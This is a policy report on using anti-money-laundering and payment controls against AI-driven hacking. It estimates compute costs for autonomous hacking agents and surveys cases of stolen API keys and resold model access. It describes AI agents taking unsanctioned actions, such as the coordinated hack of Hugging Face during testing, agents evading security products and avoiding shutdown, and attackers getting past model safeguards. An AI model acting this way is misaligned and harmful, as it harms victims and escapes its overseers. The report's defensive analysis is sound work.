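# Financial controls against AI-driven cyber operations: payments for compute and other resources

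## What are financial controls, and why use them against AI-driven hacking?

Financial controls are the measures that banks, payment companies and governments use to decide who may hold money and where it may go. For example, a bank may ask for a passport before it opens an account, and a government may forbid its citizens to do business with a named criminal. Many of these measures are based on anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, the laws that require financial firms to verify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. States wrote those laws to target drug traffickers and terrorists, and later used them against ransomware gangs and cryptocurrency thieves.

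The newer idea is to use them against hacking that AI systems carry out. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An agent that breaks into networks needs things that usually cost money, above all compute. Compute is the processing power that runs the model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. The agent may also need rented servers, network addresses, stolen passwords and occasionally a person to do something physical. If the attacker can't pay, the attack might not happen. How likely this is to work depends on who is attacking, how the money travels, and whether the attacker has to buy anything at all.

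### Who is doing the hacking

"AI hacking" can mean three quite different arrangements, and a blocked payment hits a different party in each.

In the most familiar case, a person does the hacking and uses AI as a tool. The hacker asks a model to write a convincing email or repair a broken script, then decides what to do with the result. Without AI, the same person could still hack, but more slowly. Little changes for a bank, because the hacker still has a name, a card and probably a cryptocurrency wallet, and the usual controls are no more or less effective than before.

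An agent can also do most of the work while a person, group or state (the operator) directs it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got past the safety limits of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and used it to attack about thirty targets worldwide. The agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The people behind such a campaign can still open accounts and pay bills, so a control aimed at the operator can also affect the agent.

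The attacker could also be an AI agent acting on nobody's behalf. The nearest real case dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated the hack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it was one of several recent incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned cyber actions during a test. These incidents don't show that an agent can pay for the resources it uses, because a company was running each test and supplying the machines.

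An operator could permanently lose control of an agent in several ways. The agent's goals might drift from the ones it was given, an enemy might hijack it, or many agents might interact in unforeseen ways. The police would then have no one to arrest and a bank would have no one to question, but the agent would also have no one to go to a bank for it.

### How capable, and how soon

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave the name "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) to the more dangerous end of this range. A HACCA is an AI system that can start and sustain a whole hacking campaign, from setup to final theft or sabotage, without human supervision.

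IAPS set the minimum capability for a HACCA using a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which sorts hacking operations by the people and money behind them. The scale runs from one amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days to a leading state that can put 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. A HACCA must reach at least the middle level, which is ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The ransomware gangs Conti and REvil worked at about that level.

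The definition requires operational ability as well as skill at breaking into systems. The agent must set up its own infrastructure, get compute and money, coordinate its copies and avoid shutdown, and it must keep this up for weeks or months. An agent can qualify with or without an operator, but without one it has to do all of this itself.

IAPS guessed that such systems might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolated the length of task that AI can finish, measured by how long a human expert takes, to one month of work (about 192 hours) at a 50 percent success rate. On software tasks, the best model of December 2025 could handle 6 hours 34 minutes (6.57 hours) of work, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Reaching 192 hours would take log₂(192 / 6.57), or about 4.9, doublings, which at that rate means 34 months, ending in late 2028. On hacking tasks,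 the length was only 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months, so the required 7.2 doublings would end in spring 2030. IAPS called this a sketch, not a forecast, and warned that the tests barely cover some of the necessary skills, such as staying hidden for months.

The later date already looks too late. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time for hacking tasks at 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat even that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Put 4.7 in place of 8 in the IAPS sum and 2030 becomes spring 2028. (The swap isn't quite clean. The 4.7 months applies to tasks that models finish 80 percent of the time.)

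On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still thought the situation serious enough to warn all organisations in *A major step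 change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

So AI progress on the break-in half of the HACCA definition is ahead of the IAPS schedule. Financial controls bear on the operational half, which Zero Energy didn't test. The models didn't have to find their own compute, pay for it, or keep running for months while someone tried to shut them down.

### How a payment works, and who can stop it

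Someone has to apply a financial control, so it matters who handles the payment between the payer and the seller, for example when an attacker wants to rent a server with GPUs.

If the attacker pays by card, the cloud company sends the card details to its own bank, often through a payment processor. That bank passes the request over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the available funds, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment, all within seconds. The money moves later, often after a day or more. Any of these firms can refuse the payment. The issuing bank can also reverse it when the real owner of a stolen card complains, but by then the attacker may have used the server for a week.

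A bank transfer has fewer parties. The payer instructs a bank, which subtracts the sum from the payer's account and sends a message through a clearing system, which banks share to settle what they owe one another. The recipient's bank then adds the sum to the recipient's account. Banks in different countries often have no clearing system in common, so one or more intermediaries, called correspondent banks, have to pass the payment along, and it can stop at any of them. The payer's bank and the recipient's bank are both legally required to know whose accounts they hold.

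By contrast, no bank has to approve a stablecoin transfer. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Usually a company issues the tokens and promises to redeem them at face value. A blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers, records how many tokens each address holds. To pay, the holder signs an instruction with a secret key and sends it to the network, where computers check the signature and record the transfer, typically within seconds or minutes. The holder may not have an account with anyone, because a self-hosted wallet is little more than a secret key, which any person or program can generate without an identity check.

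Cryptocurrency payments can still involve intermediaries. The large stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address. Exchange points, the businesses where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money or back, must verify their customers in many countries. But an attacker who already holds stablecoins and finds a compute seller who accepts them doesn't need an exchange point. The issuer is then the only intermediary that can stop the payment, and it would first have to learn which address to freeze.

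### Four kinds of control

An identity check, or KYC ("know your customer"), is the earliest chance to stop an attacker, because it happens before any money moves. The firm establishes who a customer is and can turn that customer away. US banks must check the identity of every "person" who opens an account. Legally, a "person" can be a human or a company but not an AI agent, so an agent can't open a bank account in its own name and needs a human, a company or a false identity to get one.

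The next control, transaction blocking, applies to customers who already have an account. A bank, card network or exchange refuses one payment because it looks like fraud, breaks a rule or is going somewhere suspicious. The rest of the customer's money is unaffected, and the customer can try to pay another way.

The firm that holds funds, or the company that issued the tokens, can freeze them, which stops the owner from moving them. In a seizure, the state takes the funds away, normally under a court order. Both depend on finding the money while a firm or a court can still reach it.

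A government imposes sanctions by listing a person, a company or even a cryptocurrency address, and everyone under its authority must then refuse to deal with them. Banks block their payments and freeze their accounts, and the threat of punishment deters suppliers who would otherwise have taken the money. Sanctions work fairly well against a known gang or a government agency, but badly against an AI agent with no operator, because there is nobody to name and the agent can quickly replace a listed wallet with a new one.

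### Why money is an indirect lever

IAPS argues that a HACCA cannot do without compute, because it needs inference (running a trained model to get output) to read, plan or type a command. IAPS treats money as less central, calling it a "circumstantial" dependency that matters mainly because it buys compute, along with other useful things such as passwords, electricity and human labour.

Attackers also don't always need to pay for access to a model. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on any sufficiently powerful machine. AISI found in 2026 that such models trail the best closed ones on hacking tasks by only four to seven months. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills would appear in the spring or early summer of 2027. Its users wouldn't have to pay the developer, but they would still need hardware to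 run it on.

A financial control therefore works indirectly. It blocks a payment, the attacker loses a server as a result, and the agent stops or slows down. Any of these steps can fail. The attacker may have another way to pay, or may already own the hardware, as a state often will. The attacker may also steal the compute, which is the worst problem for this approach because an agent built for hacking is well suited to stealing it. IAPS rates theft as just as workable as purchase and possibly more attractive, since a stolen cloud account needs no exchange and leaves no payment trail for the police to follow. Even if the attacker does pay, when one break-in costs $168 in model usage, the payment will look like thousands of legitimate ones.

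Financial controls work more directly against attacks made for money. A ransomware gang that can't collect or spend its ransom has failed, however much compute it has. The same controls are at most a nuisance to a spy agency, whose aim isn't money.

One reason to use financial controls is that they can help detect attacks that AI developers cannot see. IAPS sorts defences into four layers: delay the spread of dangerous systems, defend likely targets, detect attacks, and disrupt attacks in progress. Delay mostly means guarding powerful models against theft and restricting who may use them, while defence mostly means finding and patching software flaws. IAPS places financial controls under disruption, along with controls on compute and model access, but they also help with detection. When an attacker uses a company's model over the internet, that company can watch for abuse. When the attacker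 runs a downloaded model on rented machines, the developer sees nothing, and the remaining signs are odd patterns of server rental and payment. Cloud companies and financial firms are in a position to notice these patterns, and financial firms already have a legal duty to look for unusual payments.

IAPS describes many of its proposed countermeasures as theoretical or untested, and expects no single one to stop a sophisticated agent reliably. It also thinks disruption works best early. An agent that still depends on one cloud account and one source of funds can lose everything to a single freeze. Freezing an account does little to stop an agent that already has copies running with several providers in several countries, some of them on stolen machines.

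## What does an autonomous attacker need to pay for, and what does it cost?

An autonomous attacker is an AI agent, or a group of agents, that runs a hacking campaign with little or no human direction. It needs much the same supplies as a criminal gang, plus a lot of inference. It has to buy some of these, but can steal others or get them free.

| Input | How attackers usually get it | How they usually pay |
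|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model | Rent GPUs by the hour, or steal time on someone else's | Card or invoice at large clouds, cryptocurrency at some smaller sellers |
| Access to a company's model | Buy it by the token, or use a stolen API key | Card or prepaid credit |
| An open-weight model | Download it | Free |
| Ordinary servers | Rent them, or break into them | Card or cryptocurrency |
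| Domain names | Register them for a yearly fee | Card or cryptocurrency |
| Proxy network | Use a free one, build one from hacked routers, or rent one | Free, or cryptocurrency |
| Stolen passwords | Steal them, or buy them from a broker | Cryptocurrency |
| Human helpers | Hire them, or trick them | Bank transfer, cryptocurrency or a share of the takings |

AI companies charge for each token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, that a model reads or writes. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a paid online service, which bills the key's owner. Attackers use domain names, or web addresses, for fake login pages and for contacting hacked machines. A proxy network hides where traffic came from by passing it through other people's computers, and the best-known one, Tor, is free.

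Most of these cost little compared with compute. IAPS expects the hardware that hosts the model to be the most expensive part of a HACCA's set-up, and possibly the hardest to get and keep.

An agent working entirely on rented machines may not need human helpers, but physically installing GPUs would require a person. An agent might also want a person to pass an identity check or receive money. IAPS points out that helpers create risks for the agent, since they can get caught, grow suspicious, steal the chips, or blackmail it by threatening to switch it off.

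### How much hardware

IAPS measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and converts other chips to "H100 equivalents". It thinks the first model able to support a HACCA will have between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hosting it would take tens to hundreds of H100s. The attacker would also need tens to hundreds of virtual machines (rented slices of ordinary servers), one for each agent doing one person's work.

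In the cheaper case, a minimal set-up is about 50 to 200 H100 equivalents, which IAPS thinks a cybercrime syndicate could manage. If the model has closer to 10 trillion parameters, IAPS expects only the best-resourced groups, such as intelligence agencies and leading state-backed hackers, to run it at first.

A rough estimate based on memory gives similar numbers. A model normally has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight programming model with 480 billion parameters, takes up about 964 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least 13 H100s. At the same precision, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs at least 25, and one with 10 trillion needs at least 250. Storing each parameter in one byte halves those figures. These are minimums for one copy of the model, and they exclude the memory needed for the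 text that the agents are working on.

The estimate could be too high or too low. IAPS cites research in which small models with good supporting software beat larger ones at attacking networks of several machines, so a HACCA might need far fewer chips. An attacker could also start with a small model that earns money through simple fraud, then switch to the full model. But compute needs depend on the task, and searching non-stop for unknown software flaws takes much more than directing hacked machines or using flaws that are already public.

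### The monthly bill

Renting one H100 cost $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the bill is:

monthly bill = chips × 720 × hourly price

Fifty chips would cost 50 × 720 × $2.95 = $106,200, and 200 chips would cost $424,800. Five hundred chips, a round number for a very large model, would cost $1.06 million.

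These sums depend on which price one uses. In mid-October, completed rentals at specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the 50-chip bill would be between about $99,000 and $127,000.

The $1 million budget at the middle level of the RAND scale would pay for 50 chips for a little over nine months, or 200 chips for about ten weeks. A gang like Conti could therefore afford the low end of the IAPS estimate, but the high end would use up its budget before a long campaign was over.

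The price of renting an H100 chip depends more on the seller than on the date. Amazon's cloud business AWS charges $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity that customers reserve and prepay, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026. At that price, 50 chips cost $214,920 a month. Akash, a marketplace where separate owners rent out their machines, offers an H100 for $2.73 an hour, according to a guide on its own site, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026).

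That price gap makes it harder to price attackers out. The large clouds check their customers more closely but charge more than twice as much as a marketplace that takes cryptocurrency, so an attacker doesn't have to pay extra to avoid questions, as criminals usually do. The small sellers have less capacity, though. IAPS found one of them advertising "hundreds" of H100s in total, so an attacker who wanted 200 at once might have to split the order or use a large cloud.

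### Two cheaper set-ups

An attacker who doesn't want to run a cluster can buy access to someone else's model and pay by the token. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test cost $168 over 15.4 hours, or about $10.90 an hour. At that rate, one agent running continuously for a month would cost about $7,900.

A cluster can serve many agents at once, so it is fairer to compare its cost with that of a team. Ten such agents, to match the ten hackers at RAND's middle level, would cost about $79,000 a month, only a quarter less than the $106,200 for the smallest cluster. The main advantage of paying by the token is that the attacker can stop at any time. Someone who wants a single break-in can spend $168 instead of paying for a whole cluster.

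Open-weight models are far cheaper by the token. A seller called CloudGPU charged $0.27 per million tokens read and $1.08 per million written for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November 2026, according to ModelIndex.ai's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026). Agents read much more than they write, because they go back over their notes and earlier results at every step. Suppose an agent reads 100 million tokens a day and writes 2 million. Its daily bill is $27.00 + $2.16 = $29.16, or about $875 a month. (The token counts are invented for the example. A weaker model might also need many more attempts, which could eat up the saving.)

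Buying model access by the token is risky for the attacker because the company selling it can close the account. IAPS therefore expects a HACCA to run its own model where it can and use paid access when the chance arises.

The other cheap option is to run a smaller open-weight model on hardware the attacker owns. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 65 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single 96-gigabyte card. Renting such a card instead typically cost about $1.40 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which comes to roughly $1,000 a month of continuous use.

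Buying a single H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, without a server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). The same money would rent an H100 for 12 to 16 months at $2.95 an hour. After the purchase, the main expense is electricity. A card drawing 700 watts around the clock uses 504 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $76 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Set-up | Monthly cost |
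|---|---|
| 200 rented H100s at $2.95 an hour | $424,800 |
| 50 rented H100s at $2.95 an hour | $106,200 |
| Ten agents using GPT-6.2 Astra non-stop | about $79,000 |
| One agent using GPT-6.2 Astra non-stop | about $7,900 |
| One rented 96-gigabyte card with a small model | about $1,000 |
| One agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the token counts above | about $875 |
| One H100 that the attacker already owns | about $76 for electricity |

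The costs in these rows aren't directly comparable, because the small models at the bottom are less capable than a HACCA would have to be, at least for now. IAPS notes that a single gaming card can usually run a model as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. If hacking skill follows that pattern, one card could run a model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra sometime between May and November 2027. That estimate is too uncertain for a regulator to rely on, because the pattern comes from general tests and small models may do worse on tasks that take many hours.

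Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models take a lot of expertise and computing resources to run (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*).

### What a successful break-in costs

A monthly bill shows what it costs to keep an agent running, but not what the attacker gets for the money. For that, the failures have to count as well. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, proposes a measure called expected cost per success in *When Success Rates Mislead*. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, or equivalently:

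expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If one attempt in a hundred works and each attempt costs $1, an attacker spends an average of $100 per success. Almost any criminal could afford that, even though a 1 percent success rate looks like failure on a test.

Irregular gives two measured examples, both from a model that was among the best at the time. In one task, the model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. Each run cost $3.81 and 1.7 percent of runs succeeded, so a success cost $224 on average. In the other, the model had to move from one machine to another inside a network and exploit a recently published flaw. Each run cost $40.18 and 4.16 percent succeeded, so a success cost $965 on average.

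Those rates are uncertain because each may reflect a single lucky run. One success in 59 runs is 1.7 percent, and one in 24 is just under 4.2 percent. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

The cost of a success also varies widely around the average. If each attempt has an independent 1.7 percent chance of success, an attacker needs 59 attempts on average, but one who pays for 59 still has a 36 percent chance of getting nothing. Being 95 percent sure of a success takes 175 attempts, or about $667, which is three times the average cost but still not much money.

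Successful runs cost an average of $2.87 in the first task and $7.15 in the second. They cost less than failed runs because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs continued until they hit a limit. An attacker who learned to abandon hopeless runs early could probably bring the cost below $965.

The calculation is much simpler for Zero Energy, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Its expected cost per success was therefore close to the cost of one run, which is less than in either of Irregular's examples, even though the task was to break into a whole network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so it has no expected cost per success. When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing after spending $10,000 is very different from stopping after $2.

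Finding new software flaws costs more, but is still inexpensive by the standards of professional security research. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda describes a search in which Anthropic's Mythos model made 1,000 attempts for less than $20,000, or under $20 each. The search found a bug that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed for 27 years.

All these figures come from tests, and real attacks may cost more. A live network may have defenders who notice the attempts, and an attacker may lack the software that professional testers build around a model. The formula also applies only if failed attempts do the attacker no harm. That is roughly true for a criminal who tries thousands of companies and doesn't care which ones he gets into, but not for a spy agency with one target, because a single clumsy attempt can alert the defenders and permanently close the way in.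 Irregular therefore recommends the measure for attackers with many interchangeable targets and thinks the chance of success within a few tries matters more for those with one specific target.

### How fast prices are falling

The price of renting a chip and the price of using a model have diverged. The average price of renting an H100 fell 58 percent, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.81 in December 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The fall then stopped. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 as AI companies competed for chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

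On-demand H100 rentals were sold out from February to April 2026, and the shortage probably did more to keep attackers out of the rental market than any identity check. Longer contracts were available, but they suit attackers badly because sellers vet customers and usually want about a quarter of the money in advance. Renting 50 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs $1.03 million, so the advance would be over $250,000.

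The shortage may now be ending. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. But the H100 price rose 2.1 percent in the week to November 28, so it's too early to call this a trend.

Token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose, as Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026). According to an automated DoNews item, *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the cost of tokens had dropped by nearly 60 percent since May. If that figure is right, the cost was halving every four to five months.

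Tokens can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive, because each chip produces more tokens and smaller models become able to do what only large ones could before. IAPS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. At that rate, with the rental price held at $2.95, the $106,200 bill for the 50-chip set-up would fall to between $35,000 and $53,000 after one year, and to between $12,000 and $27,000 after two. IAPS warns that the trend may not last and may not carry over fully to hacking.

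### What this means for a control that makes buying harder

Some financial controls raise the price of a purchase without stopping it, because the attacker has to pay a middleman, buy a false identity or use a more expensive seller. Suppose such a control doubled the price of compute for criminals. A Zero Energy break-in would then cost $336 instead of $168, which wouldn't deter anyone hoping for a ransom. If the compute needed for the same ability keeps falling two- to threefold a year, the cost would return to $168 within eight to twelve months.

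Large purchases are a better target for financial controls. A seller has good reason to identify an unknown customer who wants 200 H100s, which cost more than $400,000 a month. A HACCA with its own large model would have to make a purchase like this unless it stole the compute. But a rule with a fixed threshold, in dollars or in chips, will catch less every year as smaller orders become enough for the same capability. Gaming cards are already too common a purchase to stand out, and an attacker who owns one makes no further compute payments that could be blocked.

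A control can also get the attacker's account closed partway through an attack. This sets the attacker back more than a higher price would, because they lose the money already spent and have to start again. Suppose each run on a paid model needs a new account that costs $50 to set up, and half the accounts are closed just before the run would have succeeded. The expected cost per success is then ($168 + $50) ÷ 0.5 = $436. A small-time criminal might give up at $10,000 per success, but to raise the cost that far, the provider and the payment companies would have to stop about 98 of every 100 runs.

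## How do attackers who use AI get models and computing today?

Those sums apply only if the attacker pays the bill. Investigators can often reconstruct a break-in command by command, but they rarely publish how the attacker paid for the AI account, or whether anyone did. When they do, the account usually belonged to someone else.

### Cases where nobody has said who paid

The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had accounts with Anthropic. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days. Anthropic did not say how the group paid for the accounts, whose names were on them, or where the group got its servers. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether a payment check could have stopped the best-known case of AI-driven hacking.

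The same information is missing from several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic links the group behind it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The agents also registered web domains and set up servers to send phishing emails, while the people involved mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

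Registering domains and renting servers normally costs money, so the Russian group was probably making regular small purchases. Anthropic doesn't say how the group paid for these or for Claude. A state agency can easily afford both, so a higher price would hardly have mattered, and a payment control would have had to identify the buyer to stop the purchases.

Another group in the report consisted of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, including two undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and had agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned their accounts. The company doesn't offer its models in China, so the group presumably disguised its location or went through a middleman, but the report doesn't say which.

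Two ransomware cases from 2026 leave the same question open. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Sysdig, an AI agent carried out the whole attack in the first case. The agent got in through an unpatched copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and used that server to attack another machine holding a production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. When one of its logins failed, it identified the cause and sent a correct fix 31 seconds later.

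The agent was less competent at extortion. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is an example used throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, and the model may simply have repeated it from its training data. In that case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. (The address is also a working wallet, so it could belong to the operator.)

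Clark doesn't say how the attacker, which Sysdig calls JadePuffer, got its model or its control server. The agent did search the Langflow machine for API keys from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, along with cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Clark notes that an agent running on stolen keys would cost its operator almost nothing, but has no evidence that this one did. The attacks continued after they were publicized. Less than three weeks later, Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported a follow-up campaign with new malware.

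The other ransomware case involves Aur0ra, a gang of Russian speakers. The gang used Cursor, a programming assistant owned by SpaceX, to help it break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms, according to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from a working directory that a gang member mistakenly left open to the internet, which contained command history, Cursor chats and the ransomware itself.

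In that directory, the security company CloudSEK (2026) found records of more than twenty compromised organisations in nine countries between April and July 2026. The gang used AI against only some of them. Gambit Security counted ten victims against whom the gang used Claude Sonnet through Cursor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*.

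Accounts of how much the AI did also differ. CloudSEK describes Cursor mainly as a planning tool that the hacker started using in the last few weeks. The security company Sophos, which recovered Cursor files in late August, found that Cursor played a larger role (Markovic, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, 2026). The hackers broke in themselves and gave the agents logins and a target. The agents then mapped the network, looked for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little help. People took over again to deploy the ransomware.

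The gang used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added Cursor's own model and others from xAI and Moonshot. If it had an ordinary Cursor subscription, a single payment gave it access to all of them, and Anthropic would have dealt with Cursor rather than the gang. Neither CloudSEK nor Markovic says how the gang paid for Cursor or whether anyone closed its account.

The Aur0ra servers are better documented. CloudSEK found that the hacker reached every victim through rented machines, mostly in Germany and the United States. Whoever rented them to the gang could have refused. CloudSEK doesn't say how the gang paid, but a wallet the gang used for ransoms held 7 bitcoin, more than enough to rent the servers.

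### Running an attack on someone else's account

Using another person's AI account without permission is often called LLMjacking, after "large language model". It usually starts with an exposed API key. A programmer pastes a key into a settings file, which then ends up in public code, in a phone app that anyone can download, or on a computer infected with password-stealing malware. A thief finds the key, checks that it works and starts sending requests, and the AI company bills the owner for them.

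So an innocent customer makes the payment. That customer has a valid card and a record of paying on time, and may have passed an identity check years ago. A bank looking for suspicious payers would find nothing wrong, at least until the bill became unusually large.

Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, who ran a whole campaign this way in the spring of 2026. The hacker wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, then spread requests across the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The targets were European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Over a month, this one person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets without paying for a model. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, some of which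 listed people's political opinions.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, one agent running continuously for a month would cost about $7,900. The hacktivist used Claude, probably not continuously, so the real cost may have been quite different. But a bill of that size could deter a lone activist and would hardly matter to a ransomware gang, so theft is most useful to attackers who would otherwise be put off by the price.

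Other attackers in the same report began with access of their own and switched to stolen keys later. They include several people suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals company data and threatens to publish it. They took victims' AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another break-in went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud account in about three hours.

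One of the suspected affiliates also ran ten virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, which downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the machines. The same person was building an online shop for stolen payment-card records and so would have had plenty of stolen cards to use, but there is no evidence that any of them paid for the machines. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the group and alerted the authorities and the victims.

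A Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel-booking and financial companies used software that tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its API keys, then automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones. Over four days, the attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Anthropic disrupted this campaign too, but doesn't say how the attacker paid for the original keys.

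Some attackers plan for losing a key. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini model to work out how to operate the victim's phone. Its operators can send it a new Gemini key over the internet, so cancelling the old one only stops the malware until they find another. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, but doesn't say how the operators got their keys.

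### What the victims pay

Okta, a company that sells login software, cites three recent victims of AI theft. One organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million. A company that tests AI lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, and a software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000.

At $168 per run, $25,000 would pay for about 149 runs of the Zero Energy test, and $1 million for nearly 6,000. The largest bill is close to the budget of a hacking operation at RAND's middle level. But Okta doesn't say who used the access or what they used it for. A bill that size could come from hundreds of people who bought cheap access to write software.

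OpenAI, Anthropic and others let customers limit losses from stolen keys by capping what each key can spend. A cap of $500 a month would have kept the architect's loss to about $500 in any one month, but it wouldn't stop a thief who takes a little from each of many keys. According to Okta, some AI companies also log out customers whose accounts show signs of theft and remove their payment cards. Removing the cards is a financial control that the AI company can apply without involving a bank.

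### Where the stolen keys come from

To see how much stolen access is available, Okta examined a batch of data that criminals had given away on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. Malware had collected it from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Sellers release batches like this as free samples to attract subscribers.

Okta found 24 working API keys for AI services in the batch, or about one for every 245 computers. It also found many session tokens, the data that keeps a browser logged in. A thief who copies a token can often enter the account without a password or a second login code. The batch held 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 hadn't expired.

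Okta also says that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens, but this makes the problem look bigger than it is because the figure depends on Google tokens, which turned up on 4,144 machines. A Google token covers email and everything else Google offers, so it doesn't show that the owner used AI. Anthropic's tokens turned up on 404 machines, or 7 percent. An unexpired token may also fail if the owner's company noticed the theft and reset the account.

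Even so, 24 working keys is a lot for something that cost nothing. The hacktivist needed only enough keys to keep one campaign going.

Attackers can also get many keys at once by hacking software that connects companies to AI services. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that lets a company reach several AI providers through one connection. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this could have exposed a large number of AI keys. TeamPCP made money from the passwords and keys it stole by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

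### Buying from a reseller

Attackers can buy access from people who steal keys instead of stealing keys themselves. According to Anthropic, thieves often sell keys to brokers, and the brokers supply resellers, who use each key until it runs out or stops working and then replace it. Attackers also buy from the brokers.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found more than half a dozen resellers of access to AI models advertising in criminal forums and on messaging apps, typically at 70 to 90 percent below the official subscription price. Many ask for no personal information and take cryptocurrency. The customer's requests pass through the reseller, so the AI company may never learn who sent them.

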